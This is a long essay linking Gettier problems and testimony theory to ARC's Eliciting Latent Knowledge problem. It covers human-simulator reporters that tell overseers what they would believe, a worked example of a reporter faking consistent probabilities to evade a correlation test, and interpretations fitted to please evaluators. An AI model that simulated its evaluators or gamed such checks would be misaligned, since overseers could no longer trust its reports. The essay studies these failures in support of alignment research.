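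## Why better labels, simplicity and consistency do not single out the honest reporter

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that a stricter standard of support cannot exclude lucky truths as long as a false belief could still meet that standard. Her argument applies to almost any theory that treats knowledge as true belief plus something else, such as good evidence, a reliable method or mental faculties that work properly.

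The argument's recipe starts with a false belief that has the extra ingredient in full. Such a belief must exist, because otherwise the ingredient would guarantee truth. The belief is false through bad luck. The recipe then adds good luck by changing a fact that has nothing to do with the person's support for the belief, so that the belief comes out true. The support is as strong as before, but the person still doesn't know.

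In one of Zagzebski's examples, Mary often recognises her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. One evening the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks like him and who Mary has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is false, although her eyes are working as well as usual. Now suppose that her husband is also in the room, sitting where she cannot see him. Her belief is then true, but she does not know it to be true.

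The vault example already includes both stages. In state 3, the answer is false despite the perfect record behind it. In state 4, an inner door happens to hold, which adds the good luck.

The recipe does not work against a condition that no false belief can satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of requiring that the fact cause the belief, since something that is not a fact cannot cause anything. (Henry's barn is a counterexample to that theory for a different reason.) Few philosophers have been willing to say that justification guarantees truth. But Trenton Merricks, in *Warrant entails Truth* (1995), argues that "warrant" does, using the word for whatever distinguishes knowledge from merely true belief. He notes that Goldman's account and several others already have this consequence. Zagzebski mentions that one could also avoid the recipe's counterexamples by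 loosening the link between justification and truth so much that lucky truths count as knowledge, or by adding a clause about luck to the definition.

### Half of a Gettier case

ARC's game between a builder and a breaker follows the first half of this recipe. Zagzebski looks for a false belief that has the extra ingredient. Similarly, the breaker looks for a dishonest reporter that passes the builder's proposed test of honesty, such as agreement with a certain set of labels. The breaker can stop there, because a wrong answer is enough to lose the diamond. Zagzebski needs the second stroke of luck because she wants a belief that is true but not known.

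Zagzebski's argument needs only a possible false belief, but the breaker needs more than a possible bad reporter, because a training method can still be perfectly good if training never finds that reporter. The breaker must describe a coherent situation in which nothing in training would favor the honest reporter. In practice this means showing that the bad one would do as well on the labels and be penalized no more heavily, so much of the argument is about penalties. This requirement also means that defeating one proposal does not defeat the next. When Christiano and colleagues published their report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

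If a condition on knowledge entails truth, the separate truth condition becomes redundant, and the definition may seem to assume what it was meant to explain. Developers don't have this problem. They would welcome a condition that only honest reporters could meet, but they need to be able to apply it without already knowing what the predictor knows. Rewarding only honest answers would guarantee honesty, but nobody can compute that reward when tampering is hidden.

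The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about evaluation simulators comes closest to Zagzebski's general conclusion, since it rules out any guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem applies even to competent agents, including "robustly capable" ones, which choose the best policy for their training objective however their environment changes. For instance, a robustly capable weather reporter would stop relying on a wind gauge once it learned that the gauge had jammed. But the theorem rules out only a guarantee based on behaviour alone. Some strategy based on behaviour might still usually work, and a strategy that also examines how a reporter computes its answers might do better.

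### Labels from people who know more

The simplest training method uses human verdicts as labels, and the simulator reproduces those exactly. ARC first tries to improve on this by taking labels from someone who knows more than a person watching the video. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the result.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera, given enough time. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who studies the plan thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. The gap can be far wider. An operator can write and encrypt a message in a moment, while an observer might need an impossibly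 long time to recover it.

The surviving bad reporter simulates a better observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. The earlier observer missed the operator's trick, but a human could have understood it. A reporter that does the best inference it can with human concepts will therefore find weakness 9 whenever the predictor has found it. If the predictor has missed it too, the translator is also wrong. Either way, no training example favours the translator. The two reporters differ only when the vault's own AI finds an attack that no human could have planned, perhaps one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that physicists have not discovered.

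The natural response is to teach people the missing physics. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that human understanding keeps up with the predictor's. Researchers have proposed ways to keep such assistants honest, such as debate and amplification, which roughly speaking break a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works.

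The objection is that people may not be able to learn what the predictor knows with a similar amount of computing. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adopts any change that improves its forecasts, whereas people extend their understanding through changes that make sense to them. For example, training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take much more computing than training a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computing than the unsafe system, because otherwise someone will be tempted to build the unsafe one. Within that limit, people may never learn about the transistors. The surviving reporter does the best inference it can in the best model of the world that people and their assistants can reach. A builder could defeat this objection by showing that people doing science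 can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar computing, but nobody has shown this.

ARC's third proposal, *imitative generalization*, therefore uses gradient descent on the human side as well. It searches through possible changes to the human's model of the world for the one that lets people best predict what the video will show. If it works, people end up with a model as good as the predictor's and can use it to label cases they could not label before.

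The best-predicting model may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People using it could forecast every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. Worse, the model could keep a node called "diamond" but change what it stands for without anyone noticing. ARC calls the task of matching the parts of such a model to familiar concepts *ontology identification*. Christiano and colleagues think a change from rigid bodies to atoms is unlikely, though it is the easiest kind of mismatch to picture. They worry more about models whose workings no human would recognise as concepts of any kind.

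It may still be possible to match a model's internal workings to the things humans understand. If someone gave humanity the program that runs our universe and a way to watch it run, we might find ourselves in it much sooner than we could have discovered its laws. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. However, nobody has explained how to recognise the right match in an arbitrary model. Without a way to do so, a search for a reporter that gives plausible answers may again find a human simulator.

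### Better evaluators without end

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK prize results* describes entries to its early 2022 contest for new ideas. Some proposed training in simulated worlds, where the developers would know every fact and could label each case correctly. ARC doubts that anyone can build simulations that are varied and realistic enough. If the developers also train on real footage, a reporter could learn to translate honestly only in the simulations.

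Other entrants imagined a series of evaluators, each more careful than the last. The developers would train the reporter on labels from evaluators 1 to N and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any of them, who still misses some tampering. The developers could prevent this by tagging every label with its evaluator's number, since simulating a single good evaluator would not reproduce the weaker ones' mistakes. But the simplest reporter that fits the tagged data may be a model of how each evaluator produced their labels, and it could behave strangely when someone asks it for the labels of an evaluator who never existed.

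*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar idea to language models. It conditions the model on oversight of varying quality during training, in the hope that the model will respond to an "ideal" evaluator when it is used. ARC's objection applies if the ideal evaluator is better than any used in training. But the objection concerns what could happen in the worst case, and experiments are needed to find out how well real models extrapolate.

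Epistemologists made a similar series of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s. They added *defeasibility conditions*, which require roughly that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Zagzebski argues that if the condition covers all possible evidence, no false belief can meet it, because some fact would always expose the mistake. If it covers less, her recipe still produces Gettier cases. In her example, Dr Jones diagnoses virus X from symptoms that fit no other known virus and from a blood test that shows very high antibody levels. An unknown virus is actually causing the symptoms, and the patient's unusual biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. All the evidence Dr Jones can get supports her diagnosis. The patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the test, so her diagnosis is true, but she doesn't know that he has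 virus X.

Better labels have the same effect as a stronger defeasibility condition. They exclude reporters that simulate a careless person but leave those that simulate a person with more evidence. ARC accepts that successive improvements might eventually reach the truth. It uses "human simulator" to mean a simulator of people at the limit of a process in which AI helps them train better AI, which then helps them further. Such a simulator could be right about everything, or it could require too much computation to be selected by training. The builder would have to show that one of these is true.

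*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It represents each course of events by the strengths of various features, and finds that labels on cases people understand are sufficient if the features of those cases vary in enough independent ways. This is because, if the answer is a weighted sum of the features, only one set of weights then fits the labelled cases, and those weights also apply to cases that nobody understands.

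Whether this would help the vault's owner depends on which features the predictor has. Suppose one represents the diamond and another represents the human verdict. The two agree in every case that people understand, because the verdict is correct in those cases. Weight can then move from one feature to the other without changing any answer in the training set. The translator puts all the weight on the diamond, while the simulator puts it all on the verdict, and no collection of well-understood cases can be varied enough to separate them.

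### Wrong labels

The discussion so far has assumed that every label is correct. Systematic labelling mistakes favour the simulator because it reproduces them. If the labellers miss a few cases of tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and training counts this correct answer as an error.

Many training methods minimise the average loss L plus a penalty R on some undesirable feature of the model, multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty is called a regulariser. Suppose that the simulator's loss is zero and that the translator loses ε on average because of wrong labels. Training then prefers the translator only if

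λ × (R(simulator) − R(translator)) > ε

The left-hand side is the margin for errors in the labels. If the labels are perfect, ε is zero and any difference in the translator's favour is enough. If the penalty favours the simulator or treats the two alike, there is no margin. Christiano and colleagues therefore put finding a suitable penalty first. They think a method that reliably chose the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few mistakes, and they have several ideas for keeping the number small.

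One option is to stop asking the reporter to match human answers exactly. The developers generate an alternative answer and penalise the reporter only if a person is confident that the reporter's answer is clearly worse. An honest answer should then seldom be penalised. This works badly for probabilities, though. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10 percent chance has not made an unambiguous mistake. ARC suggests drawing many samples from the predictor instead, each describing one definite course of events.

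An AI critic could also look for ways a label might be wrong. It would not matter if the critic often left people undecided, as long as they remained confident about a reasonable number of cases. ARC considers error rates as low as one in a billion, and does not think that much confidence is extraordinary when someone is pointing out every way you could be mistaken.

A reporter that learns from fewer examples would help too. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will usually leave none of them wrong. But some ways of speeding up learning favour the simulator. For example, the reporter could reuse the predictor's parameters, but these may already include a good model of how people think. Finally, if a few labels determine whether training finds the translator or the simulator, those labels should have unusually large effects on the reporter's answers in confusing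 cases. The developers could search for such labels and recheck or discard them.

### Penalties on complexity and time

If both reporters fit the labels equally well, the penalty determines which one training selects. A penalty on complexity seems at first to favor the translator, which only needs to find each concept in the predictor's state. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans reason, including how their concepts relate to one another. The developers could widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator that reports only on the diamond needs to find only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the whole human model to work out what someone would conclude about the diamond.

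The simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor's model. If the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics, a translator that counts the people in it has to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people. Every extra layer can make the translator longer without adding anything to the simulator. This has no obvious limit, so if the predictor's model is different enough from the human's, the simulator is simpler, even for one narrow question.

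A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, although it gives the translator a better chance. With something like ten trillion nodes in the predictor, just looking at them all could take a lot of computing time. But the translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to do its own from the video, which can be very hard. Since the simulator does the best it can in the time available, a tight limit might make it less accurate and so reveal it.

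The penalty fails if the training cases do not require hard inference. Some inferences, such as reading a well-encrypted message, are practically impossible, but they would probably defeat the translator too, so they would not favour it. The developers need cases that are hard for someone who has only the video and easy for someone who can consult the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that a clever dataset would contain enough of these cases, and they are much more hopeful about this approach than about the proposals about labels. They also considered penalising reporters that read variables the predictor computes late, and reporters that work with many different predictors, but found counterexamples to both proposals.

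### Two reporters in the Game of Life

To illustrate how translation might be more demanding than simulation, the ELK report describes both reporters as short programs in a world with exact rules, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

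The predictor knows these rules and represents the world as a set of possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. Humans in this world observe only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They explain changes in these totals by imagining objects. Type D objects have size 5 and move diagonally, while type E objects have size 13 and move along rows or columns. When humans cannot tell what is happening in a region, they call it "active" or "stable", and they have learned that an active region emits a D on 2 percent of steps.

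Suppose that someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place at time 30. Let P(h) be the probability that the predictor gives to a history h. The direct translator knows the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D:

D = sum of P(h) over all histories h in which that pattern is at that place at time 30

The human simulator never looks for the pattern. For each history it works out the totals that people would see, c(h), and then how confident those totals would make them that there is a D:

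H = sum over all histories h of P(h) × P_human(D at that place at time 30, given c(h))

If some other arrangement of cells produced the same totals, the simulator would report it as a D and the translator would not.

The translator has to store the pattern of every object and compare each pattern with the grid cell by cell, so its length and running time both grow in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. The simulator stores only the rules that people use, such as how fast a D moves and how often one appears. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the length of these rules and the time needed to apply them grow more slowly than the number of cells.

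In an invented example, there are five types of object with n cells each, storing a pattern takes one bit per cell, and the human rules take 5,000 bits plus 100 times the square root of n. With 10 cells per object, the translator needs 50 bits and the simulator about 5,300, so a penalty on complexity selects the translator. With 10,000 cells per object, the translator needs 50,000 bits and the simulator 15,000, so the same penalty selects the simulator. The two need the same number of bits at roughly 1,900 cells per object. The predictor's rules are the same short list throughout, so a simple predictor does not ensure that translation is simple.

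The example assumes that the human rules grow more slowly. If that were false, the penalty would continue to favour the translator. The example is coherent, which is enough for the breaker, but it does not show that real predictors are like this.

Several entrants in ARC's contest tried to avoid the crossover by training a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. Translation is probably the simplest option for the small predictor at the start, and updating the translator might always take a smaller change than switching to simulation. ARC objects that a predictor may acquire a second way of representing the world, as when a model that tracks single cells begins to track whole moving patterns. The translator would then need a new part all at once, and adding a simulator for that part might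 be a smaller change. Whether the resulting reporter was honest would depend on how the predictor happened to store the information.

### Correlations that give the simulator away

The proposals so far judge each answer separately. The simulator is easier to detect by comparing its answers across many inputs, because it gives the most convincing answer to each one, whether or not the answers are consistent. For example, it may report tampering when a sign of it is visible and deny tampering in an almost identical case where the sign is hidden.

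Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. In some cases, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2 percent of these cases. People know these figures, so when the diamond looks safe, they give tampering a probability of about 50 percent rather than answering yes or no.

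Some of the vault's plans have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor represents that this can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera, so it assigns a 49 percent chance of tampering to plans with X. People can notice X but do not see why it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent. The chance of stopping the robber remains 1 percent.

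The translator reports what the predictor represents. It treats tampering and stopping the robber as independent, so the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49 percent. The diamond looks safe if at least one of them happens, which has a probability of 1 − 0.51 × 0.99, or 49.5 percent.

The simulator takes this 49.5 percent from the predictor, because it uses the predicted footage, but it interprets the footage as a person would. A person would put the probability that the diamond looks safe at 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent, and the probability of both tampering and a successful defence at 0.01 percent. If the diamond looks safe, the person therefore gives the combination a probability of 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.5 percent, and splits the rest equally between tampering alone and a successful defence alone. Multiplying these probabilities by 49.5 percent gives the simulator's overall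 figures.

| Given feature X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the robber is stopped | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| The robber is stopped, no tampering | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

The ELK report gives 0.5 percent for the simulator's top row, which is the probability given that the diamond looks safe. The report calculates its other figures by also multiplying by the chance that the diamond looks safe, which would make this one 0.25 percent. The correction slightly strengthens the argument. The simulator assigns a total probability of about 25 percent to tampering and the same to stopping the robber. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The simulator's probability for both is about 25 times smaller, and the correlation between them is −0.32, compared with zero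 for the translator.

The correlation is negative because someone who sees a safe-looking diamond needs only one explanation, and having found one has little reason to add the other. This causes no correlation overall if the diamond looks safe as often as people expect. Given X, however, it looks safe about 25 times as often as they expect, and the simulator applies the same two competing explanations to all the extra cases. If the diamond looked safe less often than people expected, the correlation would be positive. Someone who knows which way people's expectations are wrong can therefore predict the simulator's correlation and penalise it. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, perhaps because the system has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still show a more negative correlation than the honest reporter.

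### Faking the right correlations

A bad reporter can avoid this penalty. It starts with the simulator's probabilities and looks for a feature of the current case, such as X, that is likely to produce a suspicious correlation between two other events. It then works out the direction of the correlation and shifts its answers the other way, without changing what it predicts about the footage. It repeats this for enough combinations to pass the test.

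With the figures in the table, the reporter can easily make tampering and stopping the robber independent while keeping the chance that the diamond looks safe at 49.5 percent. It gives each event a probability of 28.9 percent, and both together 8.4 percent. The suspicious correlation is now zero, as it is for the translator, but an owner who relied on the reporter would still be badly wrong about the diamond. The reporter gives the robber a 29 percent chance of failing in these cases, when the true figure is 1 percent.

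The test could even favour such a reporter over the honest one. Some of people's expectations are mistaken, so honest answers will sometimes look odd to them, while a bad reporter can adjust its answers until none look odd. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this rules out tests of consistency.

Christiano and colleagues had hoped that faking consistency would at least take a lot of computation. If the developers choose at random which answers to compare, the reporter has to be consistent across an enormous number of possible combinations, and answering honestly might take the least work. The step in faking that takes the most computation is finding out which way people are wrong about X, since that seems to require running the predictor on many cases. But a smaller model might be enough. Suppose that the human's model has size N, an intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor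 has size 10¹²N. If the intermediate model is good enough to expose the human mistake, the reporter could run it a million times using around 2 × 10⁶N of computation, which is 500,000 times less than one run of the predictor. This assumes that a suitable intermediate model exists, and they call the argument far from watertight. They think it quite possible that some test of consistency would give honest translation a large advantage.

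Several contest entrants wanted to compare different reporters, rather than one reporter's answers to different inputs, and keep those that agreed with the rest. But if training tends to produce simulators, most reporters will agree with one another and this test will reject an honest one. Christiano and colleagues instead recommend that a developer who had to act now train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person would see nothing wrong is probably not just simulating that person. This holds only if training has not rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with the others.

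## Following the world or following the predictor's belief

An alarm from one of these reporters might be evidence about the vault, or only about the predictor. This distinction made no difference in the four-state vault, because the predictor was right about everything. If the predictor can make mistakes, an anti-luck condition could require an answer to depend either on the fact in the vault or on the predictor's representation of it.

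Suppose a plan directs a robotic arm to swap the diamond for a glass copy that looks the same on camera. The predictor may misjudge the arm's reach, and so represent the swap as succeeding when it fails, or the reverse. The footage looks the same either way, so the forecast is accurate and nothing in training corrects the mistake.

| Diamond | Predictor's representation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
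|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes (true) | Yes (true) |
| Gone | Gone | No (true) | Yes (false) |
| Gone | Present | Yes (false) | Yes (false) |
| Present | Gone | No (false) | Yes (true) |

The translator reports the predictor's belief in all four rows, so its answers are all honest, but two of them are false. In the last row, the simulator is right about the vault but misreports the predictor's belief. An owner who opened the vault then and scored both reporters would prefer the simulator.

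Friedl and colleagues judge honesty by the agent's own model and truthfulness by whether the answer matches the world. They illustrate the difference with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and repeats their call when they happen to be wrong. The other has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but wrong, the first because he had misleading information and the second because he had a bad model of the world despite good information.

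Greater capability can close this gap. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, if an agent's observations determine the answer to a question, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so honest and truthful policies are the same. But the proof requires the agent's reward to depend suitably on the world, and the predictor is rewarded only for predicting the footage accurately. Since the footage is the same whether the swap works or fails, the predictor could become excellent at its task without ever being right about the diamond. Abram Demski makes a related point in his forum post *ELK Thought Dump*. All we know about such a predictor is that it predicts its observations well, and if "truth" means only that, the definition excludes truths about people or objects in the outside world.

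### Reporting beliefs or reporting the truth

There is a case for training the reporter to say what the predictor believes, mistakes included, even though the owner wants to know about the diamond itself. Such a reporter only has to translate, whereas one that reports the truth also has to work out whatever the predictor has got wrong, which amounts to automating science and could take far more resources. When a truth reporter disagreed with the predictor, its answer would not reveal what the predictor represents, which the owner needs to know to understand why the search rated a plan highly. Someone would also still have to check that the truth reporter was right.

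On this view, ELK researchers don't need to care whether the predictor's beliefs are Gettier cases. That seems right when the luck is in the connection between the world and the predictor. But the connection between the predictor and the answer can also be lucky, as it was in state 4.

The trainers cannot see the predictor's beliefs, so they reward answers that they think are true. This may not matter for a single agent. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for truth does best by giving its own best guess. For example, a referee who trusts his linesmen should still follow them even if an infallible video review will check every call after the match. Random errors in the review may not change this incentive. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the errors, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator.

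The SmartVault is less simple because the reporter is a separate component that can depart from the predictor. Suppose the predictor regularly overestimates the arm's reach by five centimetres. A reporter trained on true labels could learn to allow for this and answer "yes" when the predictor represents a swap at the edge of the arm's range. This reporter would be more accurate than the translator but less honest in ELK's sense. Christiano and colleagues mention that if a human operator thinks of a trick that fools even the AI, training on the operator's label penalises the translator for an honest answer.

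An owner would welcome such a correction wherever they could check it. But if nobody could understand the plan, the owner couldn't tell whether a reporter that contradicted the predictor was correcting an error or giving the answer a human would give. This is a good reason to prefer a reporter that states the predictor's beliefs for the job ELK is meant to do, even though it will sometimes be wrong about the diamond.

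Measuring whether a model reports its beliefs is also hard. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a language model a factual question neutrally and then under pressure to deceive. It treats the neutral answer as the model's belief if answers to related questions agree with it. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches that belief, and as accurate if the belief matches the facts. This is a reasonable way to catch a model that changes its story under pressure, but a human simulator gives the human verdict both times, so in state 3 it would count as honest but inaccurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that without insight into what a model assesses as true, researchers have no working definition of honesty for it.

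### When a model "knew" better

Christiano and colleagues use an informal checklist of seven criteria to decide when a model knew better. Here are the criteria, applied to a reporter that wrongly answers "yes" in state 3 when asked whether the video shows what is really in the room.

| Criterion | In the vault | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about a particular thing in the world | Whether a false picture is in front of the camera | Meaning |
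| The two possible answers are very different | "Yes" and "no" | Meaning |
| The thing has observable effects, which people roughly understand | A false picture changes the footage | Causal |
| The model understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people can judge, if this lowered its loss | It answers correctly about crude tampering | Counterfactual |
| The best output depends on the thing, so outputs would score very differently if it had been otherwise | Without the picture, the screen would show an empty pedestal | Counterfactual |
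| A feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the thing, and this correlation causes a lower loss | Values that reflect the picture make the forecast accurate | Causal |
| On this input, the model's output scores much better than it would have if its answer had been right, because of the same feature | A forecast of a diamond would have failed if the camera had shown the real room | Counterfactual and causal |

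The causal criteria concern what actually produces the model's success, and the counterfactual criteria concern what would have happened in other circumstances. Neither type would be enough alone, because a value might cause good forecasts without being related to the camera, and a forecast might depend on the camera in principle even though the model was guessing.

The last criterion is harder to meet if the question is whether the diamond is in the room. If the diamond had still been there in state 3, the screen would have shown a diamond anyway, so the same forecast would have scored just as well. (Real footage might contain small differences that only the predictor would notice.) The criteria therefore support the claim that the predictor knows about the camera better than the claim that it knows about the diamond. This is acceptable for ARC's purposes, because a truthful answer about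 the camera is enough for the owner to reject the plan.

A predictor could be right by luck. Suppose it computes that a plan will make a projector throw a false picture in front of the camera. The projector's bulb fails, but a thief who knows nothing about the plan hangs up a photograph of the diamond and takes the real one. There is a false picture in front of the camera, as the predictor represented, and the forecast comes true. If the predictor has beliefs, its belief that there would be a false picture is a Gettier case.

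The first six criteria still hold, because they concern the question, the words or the model's general way of working. The seventh seems to hold as well. The forecast scores better than it would have if the camera had shown the empty room, and the model made that forecast because of the feature that usually accompanies false pictures. The case would be excluded if the feature had to reflect this particular picture, but nothing in ARC's wording clearly requires that. The result is unsurprising given Zagzebski's recipe, because a robust correlation allows exceptions, and a second accident can make the belief true in one of them.

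This is no reason for ARC to tighten its list, because it makes no difference to the owner that the predictor was right by luck. If the reporter answers that the camera shows the real room, the owner misses a warning that was available in the predictor's state and loses the diamond.

A predictor that forecasts a diamond every time, whatever the plan, would succeed only by luck. With the frequencies assumed earlier, it would be right in 95 cases out of 100, but no feature of its computation would correlate with tampering. It would fail the sixth criterion, and a reporter would have nothing to translate. The criteria therefore exclude a predictor whose success is always luck but not one that is lucky on a single occasion, which is about the right distinction for ELK.

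### Interpretations made to fit the teacher

Even a reporter built to translate the predictor's state could go wrong, because someone has to decide what the state means. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to names and sets of objects to general terms, and a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation, so being true under some interpretation is a weak requirement. For example, "The diamond is in the room" is true of a vault with no diamond if "diamond" means the pedestal.

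In logical terms, training a reporter is a search for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the teacher's answers true. The intended interpretation links the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond, but many others may fit the same answers. A translator can check a translation with speakers of both languages, but a reporter is trained on feedback from the teacher alone, and the predictor can't signal that its state has been misinterpreted.

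The extreme case is a reporter that works out the teacher's answer first and then looks for an interpretation to match. The direct translator, D(s) = q(f(s)), applies the same function f to every state. The fitted reporter computes

G(s) = q(fₛ(s)), where it picks fₛ so that q(fₛ(s)) = H(s)

G therefore gives the human simulator's answer, H(s), whenever it can find a suitable fₛ. But G may process every number in the predictor's state and can produce a dictionary under which its answer is a correct translation.

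The fitted reporter reads the whole state, but its answer doesn't depend on the part that represents the diamond. Suppose the predictor represents the diamond as present, and we change only the values that represent the diamond, leaving the footage and the plan alone. The direct translator's answer changes from "yes" to "no". The fitted reporter's answer stays the same, because it decides on the answer first and then picks a new dictionary that translates the changed state into that answer.

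Requiring a single dictionary for all states would exclude this trick but not a subtler one. A predictor that models people may represent what a viewer would believe about the diamond. A reporter could link "the diamond is in the room" to that representation and use that link in every state. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's representation of the viewer's belief, whereas an anchored answer has to depend on the representation of the fact in question.

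Christiano and colleagues see the same danger in interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs. If one neuron represents the diamond, researchers may find it fairly easily, but they could confuse it with a neuron that represents what a human thinks. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal values, and a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for.

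*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives this worry a mathematical form. It examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal values onto the algorithm's variables, swap values between inputs, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if there is no limit on the map's complexity. In experiments, non-linear maps passed the swapping test more than 80 percent of the time on untrained, randomly initialised networks.

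The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, so one option is to restrict the reporter's dictionary in advance. But this has the same difficulty as penalizing complexity. A strict limit rules out invented interpretations, and it also rules out the correct one if the predictor represents diamonds in a complicated way.

Another option is to change who supplies the labels. Someone who sees only the video and the plan gives labels that don't depend on the rest of the predictor's state, so training on them does little to make the reporter's answers depend on it. The trainers could instead ask interpretability experts what particular parts of the predictor represent and train the reporter to match their findings. The reporter would copy the experts' mistakes too, but the labels would depend on the predictor's state. The experts might not be able to supply enough of these labels.

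The intended interpretation also can't always be a word-for-word match. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, people think that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in a way people would usually attribute to miasma, ARC would want the AI to report that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern people have noticed. If a terrorist poisons the ten guests one by one, people might blame miasma again, but the AI should not agree. A reporter that fits its interpretation to the teacher would answer "miasma" in both cases. ARC would not count this as a decisive failure, since the human idea of miasma is too vague, but the example shows that a good interpretation can be loose without being arbitrary.

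### What a listener can learn

An answer can be useful to a listener even if the speaker does not believe it. Many philosophers have held that testimony, or telling someone something, works by transmitting the speaker's knowledge, so speakers cannot pass on what they do not know. Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about a schoolteacher called Stella.

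In Lackey's example, Stella is a teacher and a devout creationist. She accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and that her belief rests on faith alone, but she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her. Stella doesn't know this herself, because she doesn't believe it, but it is hard to deny that her pupils know it. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, explains her conclusion that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than the speaker's beliefs, and that what matters is whether the words are reliable.

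If Lackey is right, the owner can gain knowledge from the simulator in state 1. The camera is intact, the diamond is there, and the method that produced the answer "yes" usually gives true answers. The simulator isn't reporting the predictor's belief, but on this view that no more prevents the owner from gaining knowledge than Stella's creationism prevents her students from doing so. The owner has probably watched the video already and learns nothing new, but a colleague who heard only the answer could learn that the diamond was safe.

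The comparison is limited because Stella sets aside a belief based on faith to speak from better evidence, whereas the simulator sets aside the predictor's representation and answers from worse evidence. A closer parallel would be a biologist who has seen unpublished data that refute one chapter of the textbook but teaches the whole book as written. Her pupils can still learn from the sound chapters, much as they could by reading the book themselves, but they would be wrong to think they were getting the benefit of her expertise. The vault's owner installed the reporter to pass on the predictor's expertise.

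Robert Audi poses a dilemma for Lackey that fits the simulator even better than it fits Stella. If the pupils rely on Stella's word alone, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know, but not purely from testimony. Likewise, the simulator answers "yes" whenever a person would be convinced. An owner who has separate grounds for thinking that a plan involves no tampering may know that the diamond is safe, but that knowledge rests largely on those grounds. Carter and Nickel, following the philosopher Peter Graham, reply that Audi's second option would disqualify almost everything people learn in classrooms. That is a fair point about what to call testimony, but it doesn't help an owner who has no separate grounds.

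Sebastian Kletzl suggests that Stella's statements are indirect, and that she means "according to the experts, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. The simulator's "yes" could similarly mean "a person who saw this would say yes". Read that way, it is correct in all four states of the vault but useless for detecting tampering. Carter and Nickel object that pupils in a science class take the teacher to be talking about the world, and that she knows this and adds no qualification. The owner likewise asked about the diamond, not about what a person would say.

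A third reply, from Paul Faulkner, concedes that Stella need not know, as long as somebody earlier in the chain does. Faulkner stresses that the earlier person's knowledge explains the hearer's. This account fits the vault well if we treat the predictor as a possible knower. Its representation of the diamond helps explain the simulator's "yes" in state 1, but not in state 4, where the footage comes from the rigged camera.

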